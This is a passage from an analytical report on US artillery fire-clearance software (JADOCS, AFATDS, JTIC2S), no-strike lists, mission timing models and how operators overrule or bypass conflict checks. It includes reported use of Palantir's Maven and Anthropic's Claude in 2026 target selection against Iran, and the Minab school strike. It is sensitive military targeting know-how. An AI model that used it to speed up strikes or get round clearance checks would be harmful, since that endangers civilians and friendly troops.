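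The target's elevation also went missing, so someone had to add it by hand before sending the target on. The time of the report shifted by about six hours, although the staff had set every system to Greenwich time and checked the settings. The division's home in Colorado is six hours behind Greenwich in summer, so a hidden local-time setting may have been the cause. A shift of that size could make a sighting look much older or newer than it was.

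The division also used JADOCS to prepare attacks on places where it expected the enemy to be. If radar showed a column moving between three halts in a regular pattern, the staff created a target at the next halt, cleared the airspace early and held the mission. They gave the order to fire early enough to allow for the guns' response time and the shell's flight. If those took three minutes and two minutes, the order would go out five minutes before the column was due. This speeds up the attack, but the headquarters involved are agreeing to fire on a place before anyone has seen what will be there. If refugees stop there first, neither the conflict column in JADOCS nor the geometric test will change.

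### Geometry and agreement

JADOCS and AFATDS both compare targets with stored lines and areas, but they use the results differently.

| | AFATDS | JADOCS |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of the check | To find measures that the mission conflicts with | To coordinate the target among several headquarters |
| Response to a conflict | A warning and a clearance request to the owner | A red entry in the manager, which staff must resolve |
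| What people add | The owner's consent, or an operator's decision | The status of each headquarters and the commander's decision |
| Main weakness | A measure that nobody entered | An agreement that is out of date or came from the wrong person |

A shared table makes a missing answer easier to notice. If the air headquarters has not updated its status, every other headquarters can see that, whereas an unanswered clearance request may be visible only to its sender. But an agreement shown in the table can be out of date. If the air headquarters agrees to the attack at 10:00, the launcher moves 2 kilometres at 10:10, and an operator then corrects the grid reference in the same row, the table may still show the agreement given for the old location.

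A careful design would link each agreement to a particular location, weapon and time, and cancel it if any of these changed by more than a set amount. It would also record who gave the agreement and whether they had the authority, because a green box alone shows only that somebody with access to the table clicked on it.

### The attempt to merge the two programs

In its budget papers for fiscal 2013, the U.S. Army described JADOCS as complementary to AFATDS. That same year, the office that set requirements for fires software told Pentagon officials that AFATDS already had 90 percent of JADOCS's fires and targeting functions. Thompson, writing in Fires, called that figure inaccurate and said the office had argued that one system would cost less to maintain than two. The officials agreed, and developers began moving JADOCS functions into AFATDS with version 6.8.1.

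The programme office publicly justified the merger on grounds of simplicity as well as cost. Bailey reported in 2014 that staff without AFATDS hardware could already run missions and set intervention points in a browser, using Fires Command Web. The merged system would give everyone the same digital map. Mick Strauss, the assistant product director for JADOCS, said that improvements to the fires software would shorten response times and reduce the chance of human error. Fewer programs do mean fewer data transfers in which a grid reference can lose its last digit. However, the office's evidence was that a brigade had used Fires Command Web heavily in an exercise, which does not show that AFATDS could do the work of JADOCS.

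The 90 percent figure would not settle the matter even if it were correct, because the remaining six or seven of the 67 tools could be the ones a joint headquarters needs most. A count of functions also doesn't show how many targets each function can handle. Officers at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, raised this concern when the requirements office briefed them in November 2015.

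In March 2016 the 197th Field Artillery Brigade tested whether AFATDS could meet the demands placed on JADOCS, and concluded that it could not. The manager of both programs and representatives of the artillery school's home post, Fort Sill, reviewed the brigade's findings that November. Thompson lists these faults, among others:

- AFATDS gave users too few permissions in some shared target lists, while Fires Command Web gave them too many.
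- Fires Command Web did not attach a digital signature to its processes.
- AFATDS and JADOCS used different abbreviations.
- AFATDS had no suitable way to export reports of completed missions to a spreadsheet, which made it harder for commanders and intelligence staff to analyse them.
- AFATDS matched weapons to targets less efficiently than the specialist software for that task.

The permissions and the missing signature matter most for clearance. If too many people can change a record and there is no proof of who changed it, other headquarters cannot rely on the agreement it shows.

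The brigade also ran into a limit of 12 aim points per target while deployed. Some of its targets had between 15 and 22, so the staff had to build them twice, which took longer and made errors more likely. If a staff splits a target into one record with 12 aim points and another with 10, a headquarters clearing the attack may also approve the first record and miss the second.

Thompson's other main evidence came from Korea, where American and South Korean forces prepare to answer a large artillery attack from the North. Thompson was the senior targeting officer of the 210th Field Artillery Brigade there from August 2015 to August 2016. In three exercises, AFATDS had trouble handling the volume of fires, and the brigade used JADOCS for coordination and as an archive for the AFATDS database. Thompson gives no mission counts or processing times, so it is unclear how far AFATDS fell short or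 whether faster computers would have solved the problem.

Thompson also argues from availability, the share of time that a system works when people need it. If F is the average time between failures and D is the average time to restore service, then

availability = F / (F + D).

A program that runs for 198 hours between failures and takes 2 hours to repair has an availability of 99 percent. Availability is a reason to keep programs separate only if one can take over when the other fails. Two such programs with independent failures would both be down 0.01 percent of the time. But if a mission has to pass through both, as it does for the launcher in the quarry, availability falls to 98 percent. Thompson gives no failure rates for either program, so the 2016 test is a stronger argument than availability.

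### The replacement for JADOCS

The planned replacement for JADOCS is now called the Joint Targeting Integrated Command and Coordination Suite (JTIC2S). An early notice to industry, reported by Inside Defense, called for software that could coordinate joint and allied fires from battalion level up to a whole theatre. The notice also made Thompson's concern about volume a formal requirement. The software had to handle a high volume of fires, with the artillery fight in Korea as the model.

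The Army also wanted to reduce manual work. Defense One (2023) reports that JADOCS depends far more on clerical work than its successor is expected to. When a commander finds an enemy tank battalion, for example, the staff has to work out what kind of tanks it has, which services or allies have suitable weapons and whom to call. Automating the search for a weapon would save time, but the staff would still need the other headquarters to agree to the attack.

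In December 2023 the U.S. Army could not start the programme because Congress had passed only temporary funding, which does not allow new projects. The Army requested $28.6 million for fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov, a site that compiles government budget data. It has since announced the start of development.

In May 2025, soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, sent a mission from JTIC2S through AFATDS and its successor, AXS, to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The launcher carried out a dry fire mission, going through the procedure without firing a rocket. The U.S. Army described this as the first time AXS had taken part in a complete chain from targeting software to launcher. The demonstration showed that the programs could exchange a mission, which is much easier than getting several headquarters to agree on hundreds of targets at once.

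### How staffs consult no-strike lists

JADOCS and its successor can check a target only against the no-strike list they receive. In 2017 the master copy was in the Modernized Integrated Database, the Pentagon's main store of information on foreign forces and facilities. The Joint Targeting School describes it as a group of databases that copy changes to one another across hundreds of sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintained the database, while regional commands and the services were responsible for their own parts.

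The 4th Infantry Division loaded the list into JADOCS and sent changes every day to its subordinate headquarters, neighbouring units and the corps above it. Connolly also had the program installed on the military lawyers' computers. Before an operation, the lawyers could search for protected places in the areas where the division expected to find targets, and show them to the commander. This gave the staff time to question an entry before a mission depended on it.

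A list of this kind protects a place only if somebody has recognised it as protected and entered it in the right database with the right location. If any of these steps fails, the conflict column stays clear, just as it would for an empty field. Marking a large site by a single point can also make a target seem farther away than it is. If the list marks a hospital by its main entrance and the wards extend 250 metres from there, a target 400 metres from the entrance may be only 150 metres from the nearest patients.

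Even a nearly complete no-strike list can leave many places unprotected. If a country has 20,000 schools, clinics and places of worship and the list includes 99 percent of them, 200 are missing. Any of those 200 that the armed forces used to occupy are also more likely than other sites to become targets. An old record may still describe such a building as military, which could put it on a target list as well as keep it off the no-strike list.

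### The Maven Smart System

By 2026 the American military was also choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, made by the data analytics company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* calls it the Pentagon's core automation technology for targeting and reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

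The United States used Maven in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven helped them identify the most important targets and choose weapons. Maven's functions therefore overlap with those of JADOCS and its successor, but they begin earlier, with the search for targets.

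Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. The accounts may differ partly in wording, since an officer can turn a place of interest into a target with little further checking.

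### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that 123 children died, while Iran's ambassador, quoted by Reuters (2026), said 150 students had died. Klare puts the total at more than 170 people, most of them students.

Public evidence shows that the building was a school and had been one for years. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and active social media accounts. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had gained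 separate entrances by early 2016 and had an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017.

There is also strong evidence that an American missile hit the school, although President Trump blamed Iran in early March. Experts told Reuters that a video appeared to show an American Tomahawk missile striking the area. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary investigation had found the United States responsible. In July an American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The government had still not formally accepted blame.

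The cause is less certain, and by mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings. Lawmakers said the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had held it since, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the elections on 3 November.

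Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. In March, two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. Officials told The New York Times that the mistake was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of basic targeting standards and that relying on outdated images was common.

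American officials gave a more detailed account in September. They said an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but had recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. They also said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. These claims appear in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. The Decoder attributes the account of the missed note to the Los Angeles Times.

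Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The reply does not contradict the claim that staff expected a warning from Maven. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. This would also reconcile the September reports of over-reliance on AI with officials' statements in March that technology was not to blame.

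If the September reports are correct, a conflict check could have flagged the school only if the analyst's note had reached the no-strike list. With an accurate entry for the school, the check would have flagged strikes on the building and on the nearest part of the base. Assuming a 300-metre buffer, it would probably have flagged any aim point within 200 metres of the base's edge on the school's side.

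Staff can also look for outdated records directly. Every facility record could show when a person last compared it with recent images, and the program could hold any target whose last comparison was older than a set limit. These comparisons take time, so most have to happen before a campaign starts. If each takes 20 minutes, 1,000 targets need 333 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts.

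## How long clearance takes

Staffs can check target records before a campaign, but clearance happens while the target is in view, and an enemy mortar team may leave its position within minutes. Published times for fire missions are hard to compare because people start and stop the clock at different points. For example, an advertisement in FA Journal (2020) lists a time of under three minutes for mobile howitzers to complete fire missions. The advertiser sells gun mounts, so the figure covers only the gun's part of the mission, not the staff's.

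### Where the minutes go

The time from an observer's decision to request fire until the guns are ready has six parts. The table shows these parts for an invented 12-minute mission against the orchard mortar, in which two headquarters have to agree.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The observer fixes the target's position and types the request | 1 min |
| Transmission | The messages travel between stations | 30 s |
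| Geometric test | A soldier compares the target with the measures on a map | 30 s |
| Waiting for people | The owners of two measures check and reply | 8 min |
| Computing | The fire direction center calculates the firing data | 30 s |
| Laying the guns | The crews set the bearing and elevation, and load | 1 min 30 s |

If one part takes up a fraction f of the mission's time and becomes k times as fast, the mission gets shorter by a fraction f(1 − 1/k). Map checking takes one twenty-fourth of the time in this mission, so software that does it instantly saves about 4 percent. Waiting takes two-thirds, so halving the waits saves a third, or four minutes. Eliminating all the time spent on entry, transmission and computing would save only two minutes.

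Software can shorten the wait even if nobody answers faster. Suppose the eight minutes come from calling two owners in turn, at four minutes each. A program can ask both at once, so the mission waits only for the slower reply. This would halve the wait if every reply took exactly four minutes, but real reply times vary. If they follow an exponential distribution with an average of four minutes, the slower of the two takes 4 × (1 + ½), or six minutes, on average, which saves two minutes. Computing the data and laying the guns during the wait, as the Army's artillery school proposed in 2001, could save up to two more minutes.

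Most of the time saved comes from missions in which the test finds no conflict, because they skip the wait and take only four minutes. If a share c of missions conflict and each conflict adds the full eight minutes, the average is 4 + 8c minutes. In a 5-kilometre zone with evenly spread targets, a 300-metre buffer flags 23 percent of missions, for an average of 5.8 minutes, and a 600-metre buffer flags 42 percent, for an average of 7.4 minutes. A staff that telephones both neighbours every time averages 12 minutes.

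### The Colorado simulations

In 1994 the manager of the AFATDS programme asked the Colorado School of Mines to analyse future versions of the software. The contract required AFATDS to process 720 fire missions an hour at brigade level, or one every five seconds. This is six times the 120 requests an hour that AFCEA gives as the designers' aim. Army officers studying at the school built computer models of the planned third version and its radio links to test whether it would meet the requirement.

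In a 1995 model by Captain Pete Mattes, some messages took unacceptably long to pass through the system. In *Modeling the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, Roederer checked that model and built five more with different message priorities and radio bandwidths. He ran each of the six models 16 times, and statistical tests showed that the changes made a significant improvement.

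A standard formula from queueing theory explains why these two settings matter. If messages of varying length arrive at random on a shared radio channel, the average wait before sending is

wait = s × u / (1 − u),

where s is the average time to send a message and u is the share of the time that the channel is busy. With two-second messages, the wait is two seconds on a channel that is busy half the time, 18 seconds at 90 percent and 98 seconds at 98 percent. Doubling the bandwidth of the channel at 90 percent halves both s and u, and the wait drops from 18 seconds to less than one. Priorities help urgent messages by making the others wait longer. That has a cost in clearance, because a change to a no-fire area may travel on the same channel as the calls for fire.

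Slow messages delay adjust-fire missions the most. In these missions, the observer corrects single rounds before several guns fire together. Each correction has to wait for a message from the firing unit, so the delay recurs with every round.

Roederer also found that the earlier work had counted some missions two or three times. The models allowed up to two corrections in an adjust-fire mission, and the earlier work counted each correction as a new mission. By that method, 400 missions would count as 720 if 160 of them had two corrections each. After counting each mission once, Roederer concluded that AFATDS as modelled would not meet its contract.

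Meeting the contract would not have made clearance fast. In the earlier models, a mission counted as processed once it reached the brigade's fire support officer, before that officer or the owner of any measure had agreed to it. The requirement also concerned the number of missions processed an hour, not the time each one takes. If 720 missions arrive every hour and each waits eight minutes for replies, 96 missions are waiting at any moment.

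### Digital calls for fire in the desert

American brigades fight a mock enemy at the National Training Center in California while experienced trainers watch. James Nemec and Thomas Caldwell, who trained fire support staffs there, described the center's experience with digital calls for fire in the year to September 2020 in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin. They gave no processing times and did not state how many brigades or missions they observed, so their article helps explain what caused delays but not how long they lasted.

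In their description of a working system, an observer takes a grid reference from a digital map and sends a request that AFATDS processes instantly at each headquarters until it becomes an order at the guns. In practice, units had trouble setting up a reliable link between the observation posts and the guns, and changed to voice almost at once. Nemec and Caldwell blamed several habits:

- Units skipped regular practice, so soldiers could not routinely operate their equipment or find faults in it.
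- The Army's readiness reports counted a fire support vehicle as fully working if its chassis met the standard, even when its targeting equipment and computer were broken. Commanders therefore had little reason to get them repaired.
- Teams that relayed radio signals over long distances did not always know how to set up the radios for data.
- Before an exercise, units tested their AFATDS computers without switching off the local network. The messages got through, and the staff wrongly assumed that the radio link was working.

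These faults slow entry and transmission. The two trainers recommended a six-week course of practice that starts in the vehicle park and moves the fire direction centers 6 to 10 kilometres away in the fourth week, so that the radios have to work at a distance. They did not report that the geometric test itself was slow or recommend changing it.

In *Innovation and Experimentation*, Buckner, Cuff and colleagues explain how a broken link causes a long delay. Battalion staffs move forward with the attack and lose their digital connection. Four staffs then report missions by voice to one brigade cell, whose soldiers have to type each mission into AFATDS. While handling six missions, the cell also loses its link to the artillery battalion and has to stop to look for the fault. Missions that pile up this way take more than 30 minutes, and some never end in an attack.

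The 30-minute figure describes a familiar pattern and is not a measured average. It covers the queue, the typing and the search for the fault, and there is no separate figure for clearance. A queue can cause such a delay even if each task is short. If six missions arrive together and one operator needs five minutes for each, the last is finished after 30 minutes.

The same article describes two brigades that improved on this in fiscal 2024. The 1st Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division put satellite terminals at its main fires cells, including the brigade's fire support element and the artillery battalion's fire direction center. According to Buckner and his co-authors, the brigade fired a record number of missions, and operators worked much faster because they could click instead of reading messages back by voice. The better connection also kept the coordination measures more accurate at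 every station, which probably made the geometric test more reliable.

The radar section of the 1st Brigade, 1st Armored Division, instead passed the positions of enemy guns by voice straight to one chosen battery, with fewer intervention points on the way. Buckner and colleagues call the improvement in response time huge, even though the brigade's digital links kept failing. A voice call can evidently be quicker than a digital message that passes through more intervention points. However, the article gives no times for either brigade, and both had trained hard for their new methods, so it is impossible to tell how much the terminals or the shorter route contributed.

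### What practice and preparation save

The clearest figure from any of these training centers is in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Decisive Action Training Environment at the National Training Center, Volume IV* (2016), where Major Jeffrey Barta reported that one brigade cut the average processing time of its fire missions by nearly 12 minutes after a full dress rehearsal. In such a rehearsal, the whole force drives its vehicles over a small-scale copy of the battlefield and tests the links from observers to guns. Missions must have averaged more than 12 minutes before the rehearsal.

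Barta collected the data himself during a single live-fire attack. He did not give the number of missions, the average before the rehearsal, or when timing started and stopped, so it is unclear whether the saving includes time spent waiting for replies from the owners of measures. The brigade had also been training for longer by the second measurement. Even so, a rehearsal does not change the software, and few claims for new software are backed by a measured saving this large. In the same volume, Captain Joseph Sanders links long processing times to poor planning that leaves an artillery battery out of position to support its cavalry squadron.

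In April 2021, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division recorded the fastest counterfire time in eight years at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Counterfire is an attack on enemy artillery, usually after a radar has tracked its shells. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Holm, who commanded the brigade's artillery battalion, wrote in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin in 2022 that the battalion had been "dreadfully slow" at counterfire in an exercise a few months before the brigade set that time. Its soldiers then practised dozens of counterfire missions a day in a simulated exercise. The staff predicted where the enemy's guns would be, drew up airspace measures in advance and pointed a battery at those positions.

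The battalion had therefore done much of the airspace planning and some of the laying before the radar detected anything, and a time measured from detection excludes this work. Holm did not publish the time. He also reported that the brigade fired the center's first mission to go digitally all the way from sensor to gun, so every earlier mission there must have included at least one step by voice or by hand. AFATDS had by then been an official system for 25 years.

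*11:59:59*, another artillery battalion's account of training in Louisiana, credits a similar gain to the layout of its headquarters. The battalion put the soldiers who handled counterfire next to its own fire direction center instead of at brigade headquarters, and missions were processed quickly. The first firing unit assigned was still so slow that enemy guns moved away before it could engage them. The battalion reassigned the job to another unit, which responded quickly and destroyed enemy howitzers on several occasions. Both units worked with the same counterfire cell, so the difference probably arose in the computing or at the guns.

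### Waiting for permission

A commander can avoid some waits by moving the coordinated fire line, since missions beyond it skip ground clearance. *Effective Lethal Fires at Brigade* (Tellado and Woods, 2025), written by two trainers at the National Training Center, describes how this works there. Once a brigade has started its attack, the division moves the line to the brigade's forward boundary and leaves it there until the brigade asks for it to be moved closer. Until then, every artillery mission in the brigade's area needs ground clearance because the whole area is short of the line. One request to move the line can spare the staff many later clearance requests, but the ground between the new line and the boundary must be free of friendly troops.

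Delegation also removes the wait for approval. One of the brigades that Buckner and his co-authors studied split its headquarters in two, with only intermittent contact between the halves. Its commander approved a table of who could decide what. This let intelligence officers at the rear site redirect aircraft and use drone-launched missiles without asking the main command post. The missions went faster because the person who saw the target already had the authority to attack it.

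In 2001 the 4th Infantry Division said that its missile attacks on mobile launchers had failed because approval was slow, as the authority to approve them was too far away. Brigade commanders thought that fires were responsive in the division's exercise that October. Both judgements can be right, because an infantry company dug into a village will usually still be there after ten minutes, while a launcher may fire and drive away.

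Suppose launchers stay in place for an average of ten minutes after detection, and any launcher still in place has the same chance of leaving in each minute. The chance that a launcher is still there t minutes after detection is then e^(−t/10).

| Change to the 12-minute mission | Time until ready to fire | Chance that the launcher is still there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | 30% |
| Instant geometric test | 11 min 30 s | 32% |
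| Waits halved | 8 min | 45% |
| No waits | 4 min | 67% |

The missile's flight time lowers all four chances. The bottom row is attractive for hitting launchers, but a mission can achieve it only if nobody has to approve the attack, or if those who must approve it have agreed in advance to an attack on a place where the launcher might appear.

Some delays happen before any of these measured times begin. *Forging Lethality* (Logan and David, 2026) reports on brigades at the Joint Multinational Readiness Center, the Army's training center in Germany. Staffs planned drone flights using the manufacturers' figures for range and endurance, but weather, batteries and a shortage of operators halved the drones' actual performance. Reports from soldiers on the ground often failed to reach the fires and intelligence cells, which delayed decisions. Many trained observers stayed with units that had not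 yet met the enemy, when they could have been watching the ground farther forward.

Logan and David give no clearance times. They recommend closer planning, rehearsals that include deliberate problems, and having the brigade send observers where it needs them. In a later paper from the same center, Heck (2026, *Masters of Friction*) warns that drones and other autonomous systems often fail under electronic attack, just when a brigade needs them most, and recommends that human observers check the systems' reports. Checking would add a step to some missions, though an early and accurate report can save more time than the check takes.

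### Ukrainian, British and newer American systems

Much shorter times have been reported for newer systems. The best-known figure is for GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that collects target reports from drones, observers and radars and offers each target to the guns best placed to hit it. Press reports in 2022 said it cut the time from a target report to firing from about 20 minutes to about one. Laying the guns alone takes longer than that in the 12-minute example, so the one-minute figure can apply only when the guns are already in position and nearly ready, and nobody has to wait for a neighbour's reply.

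Kropyva, a Ukrainian program that runs on tablets, combines a digital map with gunnery calculations. It mainly speeds up those calculations and helps crews set up a battery faster. A commander can check the map for friendly positions before firing, but this works only if somebody looks and the positions are current. Public descriptions of the two Ukrainian programs concentrate on finding targets, choosing guns and calculating firing data. They do not establish whether either program automatically compares a mission with protected areas or sends a request to the unit responsible for the ground.

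Britain's Asgard links sensors, software that helps staff choose targets, and weapons such as attack drones. The British Army tried it in Estonia in 2025, and officials said it reduced the time to find and strike a target from hours to minutes. That time includes the search for the target, so it cannot be compared with the 12-minute example, which leaves the search out. It also does not show how much of the reduction came from faster searching and how much from faster approval, or which checks a mission has to pass before a weapon is released.

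When the 4th Infantry Division fired its guns using software from the American NGC2 programme in September 2025, it showed that a mission could travel from the software to the guns. A useful figure for clearance speed would also need to cover missions that conflict with a coordination measure, because those have to wait for a person's decision.

No controlled comparison of manual and automated clearance appears to be public, for AFATDS or any of these newer systems. Such a trial would give the same missions and measures to staffs using paper maps and staffs using software, and record each of the six parts separately. It would include missions that endanger a friendly patrol or a school, since a staff can save time by checking less.

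The trial would also have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about 16σ²/d² missions, where σ is the standard deviation of the mission times. If σ is six minutes, detecting a two-minute saving takes about 144 missions in each group. Detecting the 30-second saving from an instant geometric test takes about 2,300. Missions handled by the same staff tend to resemble one another, so even with that many missions, each group would need to include several brigades.

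## How operators overrule and bypass the checks

A trial of clearance times would also need to record what operators do with the software's results, because a staff can finish a mission quickly by skipping a check. Operators can overrule a warning, change the recommended solution, accept a result without reading it, or clear the mission outside the software, by voice or chat. The table illustrates each behaviour with the orchard mortar example.

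| Behaviour | Example | Trace it could leave in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling a warning | The operator sends the mission to the guns before the neighbouring battalion has answered | An order to fire with an open clearance request |
| Changing the solution | The operator chooses another battery | New firing data, which reveal a change only if the program also keeps the old data |
| Accepting without looking | The operator clicks "Accept" after two seconds | The same message as a careful acceptance, apart from the time taken |
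| Leaving the software | The observer radios the guns and the staff clears the mission by telephone | None, unless somebody enters the mission later |

Accounts of AFATDS explain how operators overrule or bypass its checks, but rarely how often. Colonel Boatner, Colonel Allen and Major Williams described the program in Field Artillery (2002) but gave no override rate. Nemec and Caldwell did not count the missions that switched to voice at the National Training Center. In its after-action report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Third Infantry Division credited the teams in its armoured observation vehicles with 697 calls for fire, but did not say how many were digital and how many were voice.

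### Changing the software's answer

Williams explained in Field Artillery that when a mission stops for review, the fire direction officer has to open the attack options and firing data screens before accepting AFATDS's recommendation. The officer can also choose another platoon, howitzer or launcher, and AFATDS then recalculates the firing data. A shell from a different gun follows a different path, so an earlier airspace clearance may no longer apply. Williams mentions a three-dimensional check of airspace measures for rockets, but does not say whether the program repeats it when the operator switches launchers. Anyone who specifies such software should require it to repeat the check after a switch.

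Some overrides have little to do with safety. A sample screen in Williams's article shows a mission with a value of 19 that AFATDS recommends denying because no unit or system is capable of firing it. The mission has passed the filters for duplicates and excluded targets, and the options screen lists three batteries but also shows that the mission falls below the cutoff. Boatner's sample cutoff for cannon was 20, so under his settings the mission would have failed by one point. An officer who overruled this recommendation would use some shells on a minor target. A single override rate would count that decision the same as overruling a no-fire area, which might result in hitting a school.

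The Third Infantry Division reported that its artillery's default pattern of impacts did not concentrate the shells enough for fighting in Baghdad, and some missions had to be fired twice. Halfway through the battle, observers began asking for all the shells to land at one point instead. This greatly reduced the number of repeats, and the division recommended making the tighter pattern standard in cities.

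The division's observers also directed fire much closer to their own troops than a typical buffer would allow. They often placed the first rounds 400 to 600 metres from the troops and then corrected the fire to within 200 metres. Friendly soldiers stayed inside armoured vehicles and knew when the shells were coming, and nearby buildings absorbed fragments. An automatic check of friendly positions with a 300-metre buffer would have flagged the last corrections, and the officers would have had good reason to overrule it. The division judged that its task forces would have suffered far more casualties without artillery fire on occupied buildings.

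People can also replace the software's answer with a stricter one. For a long-range missile, AFATDS calculates a hazard area around the launchers and can set when it applies, so that aircraft stay away only while necessary. V Corps, the headquarters above the division, instead required planners to use fixed areas that were always in force, each 7 by 7 kilometres and reaching up to 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres). The division complained that helicopters had to fly around these areas, so the corps moved the launchers to the edges of the division's ground. This made the launcher crews less safe, because they had few weapons to defend themselves there.

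An operator has to know roughly what the right answer is to judge whether the software is wrong. An anonymous sergeant wrote on a forum for service members in 2015 that AFATDS may refuse a firing solution that experienced gunners know will work, and that soldiers who have never learned manual gunnery can't give the program the right guidance (*how has fdc changed over the years*). This is one person's opinion, and it concerns gunnery rather than clearance, but an operator who can't read the map of coordination measures would have the same difficulty judging a conflict warning.

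### Leaving out a headquarters

A commander can bypass a check by changing the procedure, without any operator overruling a warning. Early in the 2003 war, whenever a radar located an enemy gun, staff at the Third Infantry Division's tactical command post plotted the gun and where its shells were landing in the forerunner of JADOCS. They compared the gun's position with the no-strike list and detailed overhead images. If the gun was in a town or within 500 metres of a listed place, they checked whether its shells were hitting friendly troops, and if so consulted a military lawyer. When serious harm to civilians was likely, they asked the corps for approval.

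As the war went on, the division's counterfire officer cleared these missions directly with the brigade that owned the ground. Bypassing the division's command post saved a few minutes per mission. The brigade probably knew the ground better, and at least one brigade's fire support staff also had the no-strike list. But the division did not report whether the brigades also examined the images or consulted a lawyer, so it is unclear how much of the original check remained.

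A different change saved at least five minutes per engagement without removing any checks. The division's artillery headquarters sent each mission to the rocket launchers while clearance was still under way, told them to wait for the command to fire, and cancelled the mission if anyone denied it. This is a useful comparison for anyone considering removing a check to save time, although both figures are the division's own estimates.

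The division also accused V Corps, its higher headquarters, of bypassing clearance. Aircraft under corps control repeatedly attacked targets in the division's area, short of the fire support coordination line. According to the division, the corps neither asked it to open the relevant kill boxes (blocks of the battlefield where aircraft may attack without direct control) nor obtained positive clearance. The division's account does not include the corps's side. If the complaint is accurate, no warning on a division operator's screen could have prevented these attacks, because nobody had submitted them for clearance.

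### Why units go back to voice

In Iraq, units often had no digital link. The Third Infantry Division's ordinary radios reached 20 to 25 kilometres, and at one point two of its brigades were about 270 kilometres apart. The division received satellite radios a month before the invasion, but they were too slow for digital messages, and soldiers often had to repeat what they said. AFATDS worked adequately over the fixed network when units were stationary, but when they were moving it could reach only those within range of a digital radio. The division warned that without a long-range data link, staffs could miss information or transpose coordinates, both for targets and for the lines and areas on the map.

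Nemec and Caldwell observed in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin that units at the National Training Center lacked practice with their digital equipment, and that operators returned to voice especially when the fighting was intense and time was short. New observers first learn to call for fire with a map, compass and radio, then learn the digital systems and the rule that they should go back to the older method if those systems fail. The two trainers argued that soldiers who go back too early never become familiar with the digital equipment and come to assume that it does not work. Using voice can therefore cause distrust of the equipment as well as result from it.

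Some units bypassed AFATDS's normal channels by sending fire missions through Joint Capabilities Release, a messaging and tracking system in vehicles, where the requests could get lost among other traffic. DVIDS reports that units at the Army's training center in Germany often left companies or supporting units out of the database, so missions did not reach every headquarters. An observer whose request disappears will probably call by voice next time, whether a radio or a missing database entry caused the failure.

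The Army also wants its soldiers to be able to work without computers. In DVIDS's *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*, instructors cite the threat of cyber attack, and the Army has raised its standards for manual gunnery. Practising with paper charts prepares gunners to calculate firing data by hand, but to clear the mission, the staff also needs a current paper map of the coordination measures and a way to reach the owners of those measures.

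Voice is not always available when the software fails. In one brigade described in the U.S. Army's *Fires’ Cell Transition to SBU-E*, the fires cell and its communications relied on a single generator. When the generator broke down, the cell lost both AFATDS and voice. A backup radio protects against a software fault, but it needs its own power supply to protect against a generator failure.

### Clearance by chat in Afghanistan

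Text chat became a common alternative in Afghanistan, where ground units were often more than 90 kilometres apart. According to a military manual described by Public Intelligence, a website that publishes government documents, fire support staff could use chat to request clearance and coordinate airspace in seconds, while calling several agencies by radio or telephone could take several minutes. Colonel Paul Miller, a Marine communications officer who had served in Afghanistan, told a conference in 2012 that "war is fought on chat", AFCEA reported. Marines used chat for medical evacuations and situation reports as well as calls for fire.

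Chat has advantages for clearance. Everyone in the chat room sees each request at once, and officers can mention an unplotted patrol, as they could by telephone. The program can also save the conversation with timestamps for later review.

A chat program does not compare a grid reference with the no-fire areas. Somebody has to copy the target into AFATDS or check it on a map, and they can make a mistake in copying it. Silence is also harder to interpret in a chat room with 30 people, because the owner of the ground may assume that somebody else will answer. A safer arrangement would let staff discuss the mission in chat but require the owner to approve a numbered request linked to the target in the database.

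The figure of seconds comes from a manual's description of what chat can do, and Miller's remark is a general impression, so neither shows how many missions received a full check.

### The burden of false alarms

Operators have more reason to ignore warnings if most of them are needless. In the earlier model of a 5-kilometre zone with evenly spread targets, a 300-metre buffer flags 23 percent of missions and a 600-metre buffer flags 42 percent. If a staff handles 1,000 missions, and the owner of a measure would object to only 20 of them, all flagged by both buffers, then 210 of the 230 warnings from the smaller buffer are needless, as are 400 of the 420 from the larger one.

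| | 300 m buffer | 600 m buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Missions flagged | 230 | 420 |
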